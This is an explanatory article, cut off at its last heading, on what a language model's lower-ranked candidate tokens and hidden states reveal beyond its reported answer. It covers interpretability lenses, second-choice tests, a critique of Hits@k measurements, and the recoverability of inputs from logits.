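# Information in a language model's lower-ranked candidate answers that its reported answer leaves out

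## What does a language model compute besides the answer it reports?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands or more, a numerical score as a possible continuation of the text so far. The program adds one token to the reply, then runs again on the longer text until the reply is complete. Someone who asks a chatbot a question sees only the chosen tokens, and the program normally discards the scores of all the others.

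Those scores, and the internal numbers that produced them, may hold information about the question that the reply leaves out. A model that answers “Canberra” when asked for the capital of Australia may have given “Sydney” almost the same score, or a score so low that “Sydney” would hardly ever come up. The reply is the same in both cases. The reported answer is the text the model gives, and a candidate is any word or full answer that it scores as a possible reply. When the reported answer is wrong, the candidate ranked just beneath it might be correct or might be nonsense, and finding out which requires measurement.

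Information in a model's lower-ranked candidate answers may be decodable, used by the model, or reportable by it, and these three claims are easy to confuse. Information is decodable if an outside procedure can recover it from the model's internal numbers or scores. The model uses the information if changing those numbers changes its later output correspondingly. The model can report the information if it answers correctly when asked about it. Decoding information does not show that the model uses it, and a model may use information that it cannot report.

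### From a question to a ranking of tokens

Suppose a language model has to answer the question “What is the capital of Australia?” without writing out any reasoning first. The software cuts the question into tokens and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one position in the text is called a hidden state, and the series of hidden states across the layers is called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

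Layers add to this memory and do not overwrite it. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the rule as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + F(ℓ),

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ and F(ℓ) is whatever that layer computed from the state before it. After the last layer, N, the hidden state is therefore the starting vector plus the contributions of all the layers. Two kinds of component supply them. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability (the study of the inner workings of neural networks), attention modules mostly carry information between positions, while multi-layer perceptrons transform the information at a single position and often retrieve facts. In the example, attention has to bring “capital” and “Australia” together at the final position, where the reply will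 start, and some component has to fetch the name of the city.

The model then multiplies the last hidden state by a fixed table of numbers, the output matrix, which has one column for each token. The result for a token w is its logit, the raw score:

z(w) = h(N) · u(w),

with u(w) the column for w. (A rescaling step comes just before the multiplication; the formula leaves it out.) Because h(N) is a sum, the logit is a sum as well, and one can work out how much each layer added to it or took away. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, applied this to pairs of competing words. In one of their sentences GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, had to continue with “has” or “have”. They traced the difference between the two logits back through the layers to the words of the sentence, and the trail led to “report”, the noun with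 which the verb had to agree. The losing word got its score from the same layers, by the same arithmetic, as the winning one.

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Only the differences between logits matter, since a constant added to all of them cancels out, and a lead of one unit makes a token about 2.7 times as probable as its rival. Softmax never changes the order. Sorting the candidates by logit or by probability gives the same list, the final ranking, and the k highest entries in it are the top-k. Here is the example with invented numbers, on the assumption that each city is a single token and that the rest of the vocabulary scores too low to count:

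| Token | Logit | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 12 | 69.6% | 87.9% |
| Sydney | 11 | 25.6% | 11.9% |
| Melbourne | 9 | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| The | 8 | 1.3% | 0.03% |

A decoding rule picks one token from this list. The simplest strategy, according to *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024), is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so gives “Canberra” every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it gives “Sydney” in about one reply out of four. Many services let the user set a temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cuts the share of “Sydney” to 12%, again without changing the order.

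The decoding rule matters when studying wrong answers because it affects where the correct answer can rank. A model that samples can report "Sydney" by chance even when it ranks "Canberra" first. With greedy decoding, the reported token is always the top-ranked one, so if it is wrong, the correct token must rank lower.

### Tokens are not answers

A ranking of first tokens is different from a ranking of answers, although much of the literature conflates the two. “The” is in the table because a reply might begin “The capital is Canberra”. It is therefore not a competing answer, and some of the probability of the right answer is counted under “The” instead of “Canberra”.

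A whole answer's score is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. The highest-scoring answer may not begin with the most probable first token. Suppose that a question calls for a Californian city and the model gives "San Francisco" a probability of 25%, "San Diego" 20% and "Los Angeles" 40%. The first token "San" then has a probability of 45%, compared with 40% for "Los". Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, therefore produces "San Francisco" even though "Los Angeles" is more probable. Whole-answer scores also have limitations. Longer answers tend to score lower because their scores multiply more factors below one, and an answer that can be worded in several ways has its probability split among the wordings.

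Even on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, chat models do not always write the letter that scored highest at the first position. *Look at the Text* (2024) graded four models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam over many academic subjects, once by the letter with the highest first-token probability and once by the answer in the text. Gemma-7b-Inst got 30.2% by the first method and 50.8% by the second, Llama2-7b-Chat got 34.9% and 43.1%, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama got 40.2% and 47.6%. The two methods nearly agreed only for Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2, at 53.2% and 53.6%. *My Answer is C* (2024) reached a similar conclusion and added that first-token scores depend more on the format of the prompt, and favour particular options more, than the written answers do. It left open whether scores for entire answers would do better.

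These are small models from 2023 and early 2024, and the gaps may well be different now. But the mismatch matters for any study of lower-ranked candidates. If a model writes B while its first-token scores favour C, a researcher who records C as "the model's answer" will find that the second choice is often right, but this shows only that the model wrote a different answer. A study should therefore treat the written answer as the reported one and compare it with the ranking at the position where it appears. If the model reasons in writing first, that ranking already depends on everything it wrote before the answer.

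### Probes and lenses

The final ranking is the last product of the computation. Researchers have two families of tools for looking further back.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from hidden states or logits. To build one that predicts whether the reported answer is correct, a researcher would put a few thousand questions to the model, store the hidden state at the last position each time, label each state by whether the answer was right, and fit a formula g(Wh + b), where h is the stored state, W and b are the numbers to fit, and g turns the result into a prediction. The researcher would then judge the probe by its accuracy on questions left out of the fitting. High accuracy shows that the fact can be decoded from the state, but not that the model uses it, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no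 later layer picks up. If accuracy is low, the fact may still be present, and a more flexible probe might find it. But a flexible enough probe can also succeed on noise, so probes need controls.

The logit lens needs no training and no labels. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer and multiplies it by the output matrix as if it were the last one, which gives a complete ranking of tokens at that depth. Repeating this at every layer shows how a candidate's rank changes. Van Duijn and colleagues give the hypothetical example of “Paris” jumping from 100th place to first at layer 14, which would mean that components in that layer are probably responsible for retrieving the fact. *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement* (Kongmanee, 2025) argues that success with the lens is stronger evidence than success with a probe, because the answer must lie along a direction that the output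 matrix itself picks out. Failure with the lens is only weak evidence that the answer is absent. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for two open models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In a third, GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some words over others. At most layers its average word frequencies diverged from those of the final output by 4 to 5 bits (a bit is the information in one fair coin toss), compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large model from the Pythia family.

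The tuned lens is the repair that Belrose and colleagues proposed. Layers may store the same content in different formats, so for each layer they fitted a matrix M(ℓ) and a constant vector c(ℓ) that translate its hidden state into the format of the last layer:

logits(ℓ) = U · (M(ℓ) h(ℓ) + c(ℓ)),

where U is the output matrix. The training target is the model's own final distribution over tokens, not the truth. Nobody has to label anything, and the translation has no incentive to learn facts that the model lacks. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, have since made a close relative of the method cheap enough to fit 482 lenses to one Llama model with 70 billion parameters. For the study of losing candidates, though, the training target is a handicap. A lens fitted to match the final ranking tends to skip ahead to it, and so it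 may pass over the very content that the final ranking drops.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which does not use that target. The lens estimates, as an average over a thousand prompts, how a small change in a hidden state would alter the model's output at the current and later positions, and it ranks tokens by that effect. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was prompted to count to five and introspect deeply, it counted to five, and the lens also found "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's output is mostly noise, and its basic form covers only concepts that fit into a single token. The paper also gives some evidence that the model uses the content the lens finds. When the researchers suppressed that content, the model still wrote fluently but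 struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

A lens reading cannot replace an intervention of that kind. Pettyjohn and colleagues found that the components where a behaviour is most visible are not necessarily the ones where an intervention changes it most.

### A definition of unreported information

Information theory offers an exact way to say how much the scores add to the answer. Let Y be the fact of interest, A the reported answer, and L the logits or a hidden state. The uncertainty about Y, written H(Y), is the average of log₂(1/p) over the possible values of Y, where p is the probability of each value; four equally likely options make 2 bits. Unreported information is the further drop in uncertainty for someone who already has A and then gets L as well:

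I(Y; L | A) = H(Y | A) − H(Y | A, L).

This is called conditional mutual information. It is never negative, and it is zero when the reported answer already contains all the information in L about Y. It is a property of a collection of questions rather than any single one, because the uncertainty comes from not knowing which question will come next and whether the model will get it right. The answer to a given question, such as the capital of Australia, is fixed.

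When the answer is one token, the model derives A from L, using a random draw if it samples, so A cannot contain any information about Y that L lacks. The formula for unreported information therefore simplifies to I(Y; L) − I(Y; A), the information about Y in the scores minus that in the answer.

The amount of information depends on how much of L an observer can see. Many commercial services expose scores for the top 20 tokens (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, *What do your logits know?*, 2026), but only someone who runs the model can see its hidden states. Seeing more of L can add information but never removes any, and the complete set of logits is enough to reconstruct the last hidden state. The definition assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, whereas practical tests, such as the comparison of two probes in *Conditional probing* (2021), measure only the information that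 a limited reader can use.

The answer depends on what Y is, and the literature uses at least four different targets. The most obvious is the correct answer, as when the model reports “Sydney” but L points to Canberra. A weaker target is whether the reported answer is wrong. In this case, L might show that “Sydney” has a high chance of being wrong without indicating the correct answer.

Y may also be a feature of the input that nobody asked about. Fedzechkina and colleagues showed models images and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether the image contained a blue sphere. They could recover the sphere's material and size from the logits behind the "yes" or "no". The answer leaves out this information, but the information doesn't affect whether the "yes" was right.

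Finally, Y may be what the model will say later. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) cites earlier work in which a single hidden state carried information about tokens several positions ahead. This information concerns the text the model will produce, which may be false. For example, a model about to write a confident paragraph about Sydney as Australia's seat of government could hold plenty of this information and none about Canberra.

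### Four options, worked through

In an invented example, a model answers four-option questions greedily, and its first choice is right 60% of the time. When the first choice is wrong, the second is right 55% of the time, the third 30% and the fourth 15%.

| Place in the ranking | Right, given that the first choice is wrong | Right, over all questions |
|---|---|---|
| First | – | 60% |
| Second | 55% | 22% |
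| Third | 30% | 12% |
| Fourth | 15% | 6% |

If the chosen letter is no clue to which of the others is right, someone who sees only the answer gives it a 60% chance and each of the other three options 13.3%. That leaves 1.605 bits of uncertainty about the right answer. Someone who sees the whole ranking can use the last column of the table, which leaves 1.533 bits, so the ranking adds about 0.07 bits of information.

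The 0.07 bits is a small amount. If the second choice were right every time the first was wrong, the ranking would provide 0.63 bits, about nine times as much. The 0.07 bits also can't improve the first choice, because the option ranked first is still the best single guess given the whole ranking, at 60% against 22% for the next option. A researcher who measured only accuracy would therefore find no information in the ranking.

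Out of 1,000 questions, the model gets 600 right on its first attempt and 400 wrong. If someone identifies the wrong answers and the model's second choice replaces each one, 220 of them become correct and accuracy rises to 82%. Picking at random among the three remaining options would correct about 133 and raise accuracy to 73%. Using the model's ranking therefore gains nearly nine percentage points over a random pick, but only if a source other than the ranking identifies which first answers are wrong.

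Part of that information may be in the logits. Ranking the options discards the distances between their logits, and a first choice with a narrow lead is often doubtful. Suppose the size of the lead splits the questions into two equal halves, and the first choice is right 80% of the time in one half and 40% in the other. Its average accuracy is still 60%, but knowing which half a question falls in reduces the uncertainty about whether the reported answer is right from 0.971 to 0.846 bits, a gain of about 0.12. The first choice remains the best guess even in the weaker half, since the second choice is right there only 33% of the time if it keeps its 55% share of the errors. But a user who can leave the weaker half unanswered gets 80% of the rest right with the same first choices.

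## When the first choice is wrong, is the next choice better than a guess?

In the invented example, the second choice was right in 55% of the cases where the first was wrong. To measure this rate for a real model, a researcher takes the questions the model answered incorrectly and counts how often its second choice is right. The researcher then compares the rate with chance. After one wrong option is removed, a random guess among the others is right with probability 1/(m − 1), where m is the original number of options. This is 33% for four options and 50% for three. In *The improvement of contrast sensitivity with practice*, Solomon and Tyler (2016) use the same formula for experiments on human vision.

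The test leaves out questions the first choice got right because top-two accuracy would count them as successes. In that example, picking the second choice at random still gave a top-two accuracy of 73%, which could be mistaken for extra knowledge.

### A test from the study of perception

The second-choice test is older than language models. Mid-20th-century psychologists disagreed about why people miss faint signals. One theory was that a signal below a sensory threshold leaves no trace, so a person who misses it can only guess, and their second choice would also be a guess. In signal detection theory, every signal produces some sensation, but random noise sometimes produces a stronger one where there was no signal. If so, the true signal should often be the person's second choice when the first is wrong.

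In 1961 Swets, Tanner and Birdsall asked observers in which of four time intervals a visual target had appeared, and then asked for a second choice. The second choices were correct more often than the one in three expected by chance. Solomon (2007), in *Contrast discrimination*, repeated the experiment with barely visible targets, and only two of his three observers matched the earlier findings. The third, Solomon himself, did no better with his second choices than the threshold theory predicts. He also cites another group's attempt, in which only one of three observers beat chance.

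A study of touch gave clearer numbers. In *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory* (Perez, Donoso and Medina, 2010), five people chose which of three intervals contained a faint vibration on the fingertip. Their first choices were right 78% of the time. On the 223 trials where the first choice was wrong, the second was right 150 times, or 67%, compared with 50% expected from guessing. With weaker vibrations, the second choice after a wrong first choice was right between 51.5% and 60.7% of the time in each of seven sessions, a small but consistent advantage over guessing.

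The same two theories can describe a language model's errors, and they predict different accuracy for its second choices. Suppose a model answers four-option questions and gets 60% right. If it either has the answer or has no information about it, it must have the answer to about 47% of the questions and guess at the rest, and its second choices after an error will be right 33% of the time. Suppose instead that it has the same partial evidence on every question, so that the right option is 4.5 times as likely to take first place as any single wrong one. It still gets 60% right (4.5/7.5), but if the same odds apply to second place after an error, its second choice is right 69% of the time (4.5/6.5). The two models would have the same accuracy but differ by 36 percentage points on the second-choice test. Real models should fall somewhere between, if only because their evidence tends to be weakest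 on the questions they get wrong.

### Language models on multiple-choice questions

Few evaluations of language models report this number directly, although it is easy to measure. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) describes a version of the measurement. In the first round, the software picks the option with the highest logit out of four. In the second round, one of the paper's three strategies excludes that option and picks the highest of the remaining three, so chance is 33%. But the model receives feedback on its first answer between the rounds and then scores the options again, so the second pick may differ from the original runner-up.

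The "Second Chance Game" in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) gave models another attempt at questions from a baseline test. When a model changed its answer, most models moved predominantly to the option that had ranked second at baseline. The second choice is therefore fairly stable, at least in those models, though it could still be consistently wrong.

A physics question shows how that can happen. Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, put two problems to 17 versions of OpenAI's models, counting different reasoning settings as different versions. One problem was about the speed of a basketball at the bottom of a ramp. The best of its three answers treats the ball as a rolling hollow sphere. Another treats it as a solid sphere, and the crudest has it sliding without friction. Each version answered 40 times, so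 the frequencies of its answers give a rough ranking of complete answers. Six versions gave a wrong answer most often and also gave at least one other answer:

| Model and reasoning setting | Hollow sphere (right) | Solid sphere | Sliding | Right after a staged rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, minimal | 0% | 5% | 95% | 50% |
| GPT-5-nano, low | 7.5% | 32.5% | 60% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, low | 42.5% | 12.5% | 45% | 80% |
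| GPT-5, minimal | 2.5% | 87.5% | 10% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.5% | 10% | 87.5% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 85% | 10% | 46.7% |

Only one of the six models, GPT-5-mini, ranked the right answer second, whereas random ordering would put it second for three of them on average. This is a single question and the models are related, so the result can't be used to estimate how often second choices are right in general. It does show that a second choice can be worse than a guess, because a model that overlooks one complication may well overlook the next.

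The last column comes from a different experiment. The researchers inserted a made-up answer into the chat as if the model had given it, added a user's rebuttal in favour of another option, and asked the model to decide. All six versions beat the 33% expected from blind picking, while GPT-4.1-nano, which had always answered "sliding" at first, got 35%. These figures are hard to interpret as second choices, because a model can recognise a correct answer in the chat that it would hardly ever have produced itself. In four of the six pairings, one of the two inserted answers was correct, and Dunlap and colleagues note that models which had considered only sliding could discuss rolling once the chat had mentioned it.

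The lowest-ranked options provide better evidence that a model's ranking of the answers it didn't choose contains some information. *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) used a model's own scores for the option letters to remove unlikely options, then asked the question again with the remaining ones. With one worked example in the prompt, accuracy on an arithmetic test rose from 74.7% to 84.6% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 70.9% to 72.6% for a 12-billion-parameter model. Accuracy would have fallen if the removed options had often included the right one.

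However, the chance level of 1/(m − 1) doesn't account for models favouring some wrong options over others. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) tested models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that when they answered wrongly, even the small ones picked the students' most common wrong answer more than half the time. A random choice among three wrong options would pick it a third of the time. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the responses of 189 models to 31,554 questions. They predicted held-out responses more accurately by modelling which option a model chose than by modelling only whether it was right.

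When a model first picks the most tempting wrong option, the remaining wrong options are less plausible. If one of the three remaining options is absurd, a guesser who can rule it out will be right 50% of the time instead of 33%, without having any idea which of the other two is correct. Some clues may also come from the options alone. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) cites 2024 work by Balepur and colleagues in which models generally beat chance when they saw only the options. The same model's second choice with the question removed is therefore a fairer baseline than chance for the second-choice test. Without it, a result of 40% on four-option questions would mean little.

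### Counting hits among the top k

Open questions have no list of options, so the researcher has to look for the right answer among all the tokens in the vocabulary. The best-known attempt is by Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their measure is

Hits@k = N(k) / N,

where N is the number of questions and N(k) the number for which the correct answer appears among the top-k tokens. They applied it to nine open models: two versions of Llama 2, two of Llama 3, one of Llama 3.1, three of Qwen2, and Mistral-7B. The questions came from DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia, and from the film site IMDB and the book site GoodReads. The researchers split each dataset into three parts by how popular the subjects were. Decoding was greedy, and the prompt told the model to say “unsure” if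 it didn't know.

For Llama 3 8B on DBpedia, Tao and colleagues report a Hits@1 of 17.2% and a Hits@5 of 57.9%. Hits@100 is about 90%, though 100 tokens are less than a thousandth of the model's 128,000-token vocabulary. They conclude that the model has far more factual knowledge than its answers reveal, and that the problem is in expressing it.

The Hits@5 figure of 57.9% is inconsistent with the paper's detailed results, which give 48.3% for the most popular subjects, 42.4% for the middle group and 36.9% for the least popular. An average of those three cannot exceed 48.3%. Even that would be a large increase from 17%, so the discrepancy matters less than what the paper counts as a hit.

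Because an answer may consist of several tokens, Tao and colleagues count a token as a hit if it shares at least three consecutive characters with the correct answer. If the correct answer is "Canberra", the token "Can" would rightly count, but so would "number", which shares "ber", and "error", which shares "err". The wrong answer "Washington" would also count if the correct answer is "Wellington".

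One could find out how many hits are of this kind by replacing each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as the capital of another country, and repeating the count. The share of these decoys with a match in the top k would be the rate expected by chance. Tao and colleagues report no such baseline. They defend the measure by noting that the gap appears in all their datasets and that Hits@k ranks the models differently from accuracy. But chance matches would also appear in every dataset and would also have little to do with accuracy.

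A small calculation gives an idea of the size of the problem. If each token in the list has a probability q of matching a decoy, and the matches are independent, the chance of at least one match among k tokens is 1 − (1 − q)^k:

| k | Chance hits if q = 1% | Chance hits if q = 2% | Reported for Llama 3 8B, most popular DBpedia subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 48.3% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% | 61.3% |
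| 50 | 39.5% | 63.6% | 83.4% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 86.7% | 90.5% |

The values of q are invented, and the true value would depend on the length of the answers and the kind of question. On these assumptions, chance could account for most of the Hits@100 figure but not most of the Hits@5 figure. The Hits@5 conclusion is less certain than it looks, because the top five tokens are not a random sample of the vocabulary. If the question asks for a city, many of them will be the beginnings of city names, which resemble each other more than ordinary words do. This similarity could raise q, and at q = 10%, chance hits at k = 5 would already be 41%.

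Several of the paper's other findings also fit the chance explanation well. Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest model, answered only 1.2% of the questions about the most popular DBpedia subjects correctly but had a Hits@100 of 75.3% on them. Llama 2 70B answered 16.0% correctly and had a Hits@100 of 70.5%. The three models with vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens (both Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B) scored between 70.5% and 73.8%, and the six with 128,000 or more scored between 75.3% and 92.1%. Tao and colleagues attribute the newer models' higher scores to more recent training data. That may explain part of the difference, but a larger vocabulary also contains more long tokens, and a long token has more three-letter strings that could produce a match.

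Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 9.8% on the most popular DBpedia subjects to 5.1% on the least popular, while its Hits@100 fell only from 90.5% to 87.1%. Tao and colleagues take this to mean that the model retains facts about obscure subjects but fails to express them. Chance matches would produce the same pattern, because an obscure name shares three letters with other words about as often as a famous one does.

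### Blocking “unsure”

The same paper reports more modest results from a stricter experiment, in which a loose match was no longer enough because the model had to produce the answer. Tao and colleagues took the cases where a model had replied “unsure” and went down the ranking to the first informative token, skipping any that began with “uns”, were blank, had fewer than three characters or were function words. They added that token to the prompt and let the model continue from there.

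For Llama 3 8B, accuracy on the most popular DBpedia subjects rose from 9.8% to 13.6%. More than half of the model's replies on DBpedia had been uninformative (“unsure”, blank or repetitive), so if the filter acted on all of them, it turned fewer than eight in a hundred into correct answers. On IMDB the gain for the same group of subjects was 0.6 points. Other models varied a good deal:

| Model | Accuracy with greedy decoding | Accuracy with “unsure” blocked |
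|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 11.2% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.9% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.8% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2-72B | 17.3% | 20.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 16.7% |

The filter in effect tests the model's second choice when its first was to abstain. Most of these gains are small, but they are better evidence of unreported information than the large Hits@k figures, because an open question has thousands of possible answers and a blind guess would almost never be right. Llama 3 70B more than doubled its score. All figures are for the most popular DBpedia subjects.

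The filter probably also misses some correct answers, because it tries only one candidate for each question and gains nothing when the correct answer ranks just below a wrong one. The true amount of unreported knowledge in these models, which all date from 2023 and 2024, should therefore lie between the filter's gain and the Hits@k figures. That range is wide, and decoys would lower its upper end.

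### When the first token is not an answer

In these factual questions, the first informative token, such as “Sydney”, largely determines the answer. When a model works through a mathematics problem, it starts with a word like “First”, “Let” or “To” and gives the answer many tokens later, so the candidates ranked at the first position are ways to begin the reply rather than possible answers.

Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, measured how much that ranking says about the final answer. They forced a model to begin its reply with the token at a given rank, from 1 to 20, let it write the rest in the normal way, and checked the final result. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the instruction-tuned models among those they tested did almost as well from an unlikely beginning as from their favourite one:

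| Model | Rank-1 token more probable than rank-20 token by a factor of | Correct from rank 1 | Correct from rank 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | about 50,000 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | about 14 million | 92.5% | 90.3% |
| Gemma4-31B-it | about 3 million | 96.66% | 96.63% |

Gemma4-31B-it gave its top-ranked opening a probability of 99.5%, but starting from that opening improved accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points. The base version of the same model, which has had no training as an assistant, had much weaker preferences among openings, yet the choice of opening affected its accuracy more. It got 70.0% of the problems right from rank 1 and 55.3% from rank 20. Kim and No point out that the comparison cannot show which stage of the later training caused the difference. One possibility is that a tuned model recovers from an odd opening, while a base model, which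 continues whatever kind of text it is given, is more likely to continue in a way that doesn't solve the problem.

Not every tuned model's accuracy is nearly flat. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 90.1%, the largest drop among the nine tuned pairings of model and dataset, so its share of wrong answers rose from 3.6% to 9.9%. On BigMath, a harder collection, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 31.0% to 25.4%. The rank of the opening does carry some information in these cases, but very little given that the openings' probabilities differ by four or five orders of magnitude.

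Hits@k is hard to apply to replies that reason before answering, because the top-k tokens at the start of the reply contain no answers to count. The nearest equivalent is to sample many complete replies and check whether any of them reaches the right answer. (Kim and No also train models on replies that branch from different first tokens.) On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 10% with a single reply and 40% with at least one of 64 replies. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different blind guesses would include the right answer for about 6% of the problems.

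## What do the low-ranked words reveal about the input?

When a model answers a yes/no question about a picture, only a few of its tokens are possible answers, but it also scores the other hundred thousand or so. Those scores may contain information about the picture or the wording of the question. They must contain some information, for arithmetic reasons that have little to do with what the model knows.

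### Why the information has to be there

A token's logit is the dot product of the last hidden state and that token's column in the output matrix. Llama 3 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, but its hidden state contains only 4,096 numbers, so each logit gives one linear equation with 4,096 unknowns. Anyone who knows the output matrix can therefore calculate the hidden state from 4,096 logits, about 3% of the vocabulary, provided that no equation follows from the others. They can then use the hidden state to calculate all the remaining logits.

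The invented example about Australia's capital shows how this works if the hidden state has only two numbers, a and b:

| Token | Column in the output matrix | Logit when a = 2 and b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | (5, 2) | 12 |
| Sydney | (4, 3) | 11 |
| Melbourne | (4, 1) | 9 |
| The | (3, 2) | 8 |

Someone who sees only the two lowest logits can work out which token ranks first and by how much. Those logits give the equations 4a + b = 9 and 3a + 2b = 8, so a = 2 and b = 1, which puts “Canberra” at 12 and “Sydney” at 11.

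Probabilities are nearly as good as logits. The logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus a constant, which is the same for all tokens, so subtracting the log-probability of a reference token r removes it:

log P(w) − log P(r) = (u(w) − u(r)) · h.

With "The" as the reference, "Canberra" gives 2a = 4 and "Sydney" gives a + b = 3, and the solution is the same as before. Recovering these two unknowns took three probabilities, and recovering a hidden state of D numbers takes D + 1.

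An outsider who doesn't know the output matrix can recover almost as much. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) proved that D + 1 probabilities give the hidden state multiplied by an unknown but fixed matrix, which preserves all the information in the hidden state if that matrix is invertible. In practice they used D + 100 randomly chosen tokens, because the columns for some of the first D tokens were almost linear combinations of one another, making their equations nearly redundant. When equations are nearly redundant, small rounding errors in the scores become large errors in the solution.

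The hidden states in turn determine the input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that a transformer, the standard design for language models, maps different texts to different hidden states, both before and after training. In billions of comparisons on six models, the researchers found no two texts with the same states, and their algorithm rebuilds the exact text from the states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also reconstructs the text, using the last-layer states at every position, and treats the task as a search problem because only one text can be correct.

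The argument extends to a model's outputs. A system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) showed in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that, under mild conditions and given enough responses, the system prompt that produced a model's responses fits them better than any other.

Exact scores would therefore contain almost everything about a model's input, so finding some trace of the input in the low ranks is expected. But the proofs allow the scores for two different inputs to differ by a tiny amount. In practice, people have rounded scores, a limited number of examples and often only a few of the scores, so experiments are needed to show how much they can recover.

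### Was a low-ranked word considered?

A word's rank may not reflect how likely it is to be the answer, because its logit can depend entirely on the logits of other words. Suppose the example has a fifth token, “Perth”, with the column (4, 2). Its logit is 10, which puts it third. Its column is the average of those for “Sydney” and “Melbourne”, so its logit is exactly halfway between theirs, whatever the question. “Perth” would therefore come third here even if no component of the model retrieved anything about Perth. It could also never win outright, even when it was the right answer.

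Tokens that can never rank first are rare in real language models, but a milder version of the same effect is common. A hidden state that gives one token a high score also gives high scores to tokens with similar columns. A token in fifth place may therefore be a serious alternative, or it may rank highly only because its column is similar to the top token's.

A model with fewer numbers in its hidden state than tokens in its vocabulary cannot set every token's score independently. Researchers call this restriction the softmax bottleneck. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) analyzes it using a table of the logarithms of the true probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each token. The table's rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. If the rank is greater than D + 1, a model with a hidden state of D numbers must get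 the probabilities wrong in at least one context. The paper's hypothesis is that the table for natural language has a high rank.

A model can get some probabilities wrong without changing its answer. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) confirms that the table of a model's log-probabilities has a rank of at most D + 1, but finds that this limit does not constrain the top token's probability, so in theory it does not affect greedy decoding. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extends this result to the top m tokens. Its bounds show that even an output matrix of random numbers can produce accurate probabilities for fairly large values of m.

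*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), however, says the bottleneck partly limits what models can express in practice. It cites Basri and Jacobs among others in support, although they conclude that the limit may not matter much. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compared the word frequencies that follow a set of contexts in real text with the best approximation possible with a table of the permitted rank. A good approximation existed for the sampled contexts, but the transformer fell short of it, which suggests that much of its error came from something other than the bottleneck. The paper leaves open whether this would hold for a larger sample.

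On this evidence, a correct answer rarely misses first place because the output layer is unable to rank it there. The bottleneck matters more for low-ranked words. Training rewards a model for giving high probabilities to the words that come next, and once the hidden state is set to do that, the geometry of the output layer determines the scores of tens of thousands of other words. The score of a word in 40,000th place is therefore a usable measurement of the hidden state, but poor evidence that the model treated the word as a possible answer.

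### Yes/no questions about pictures

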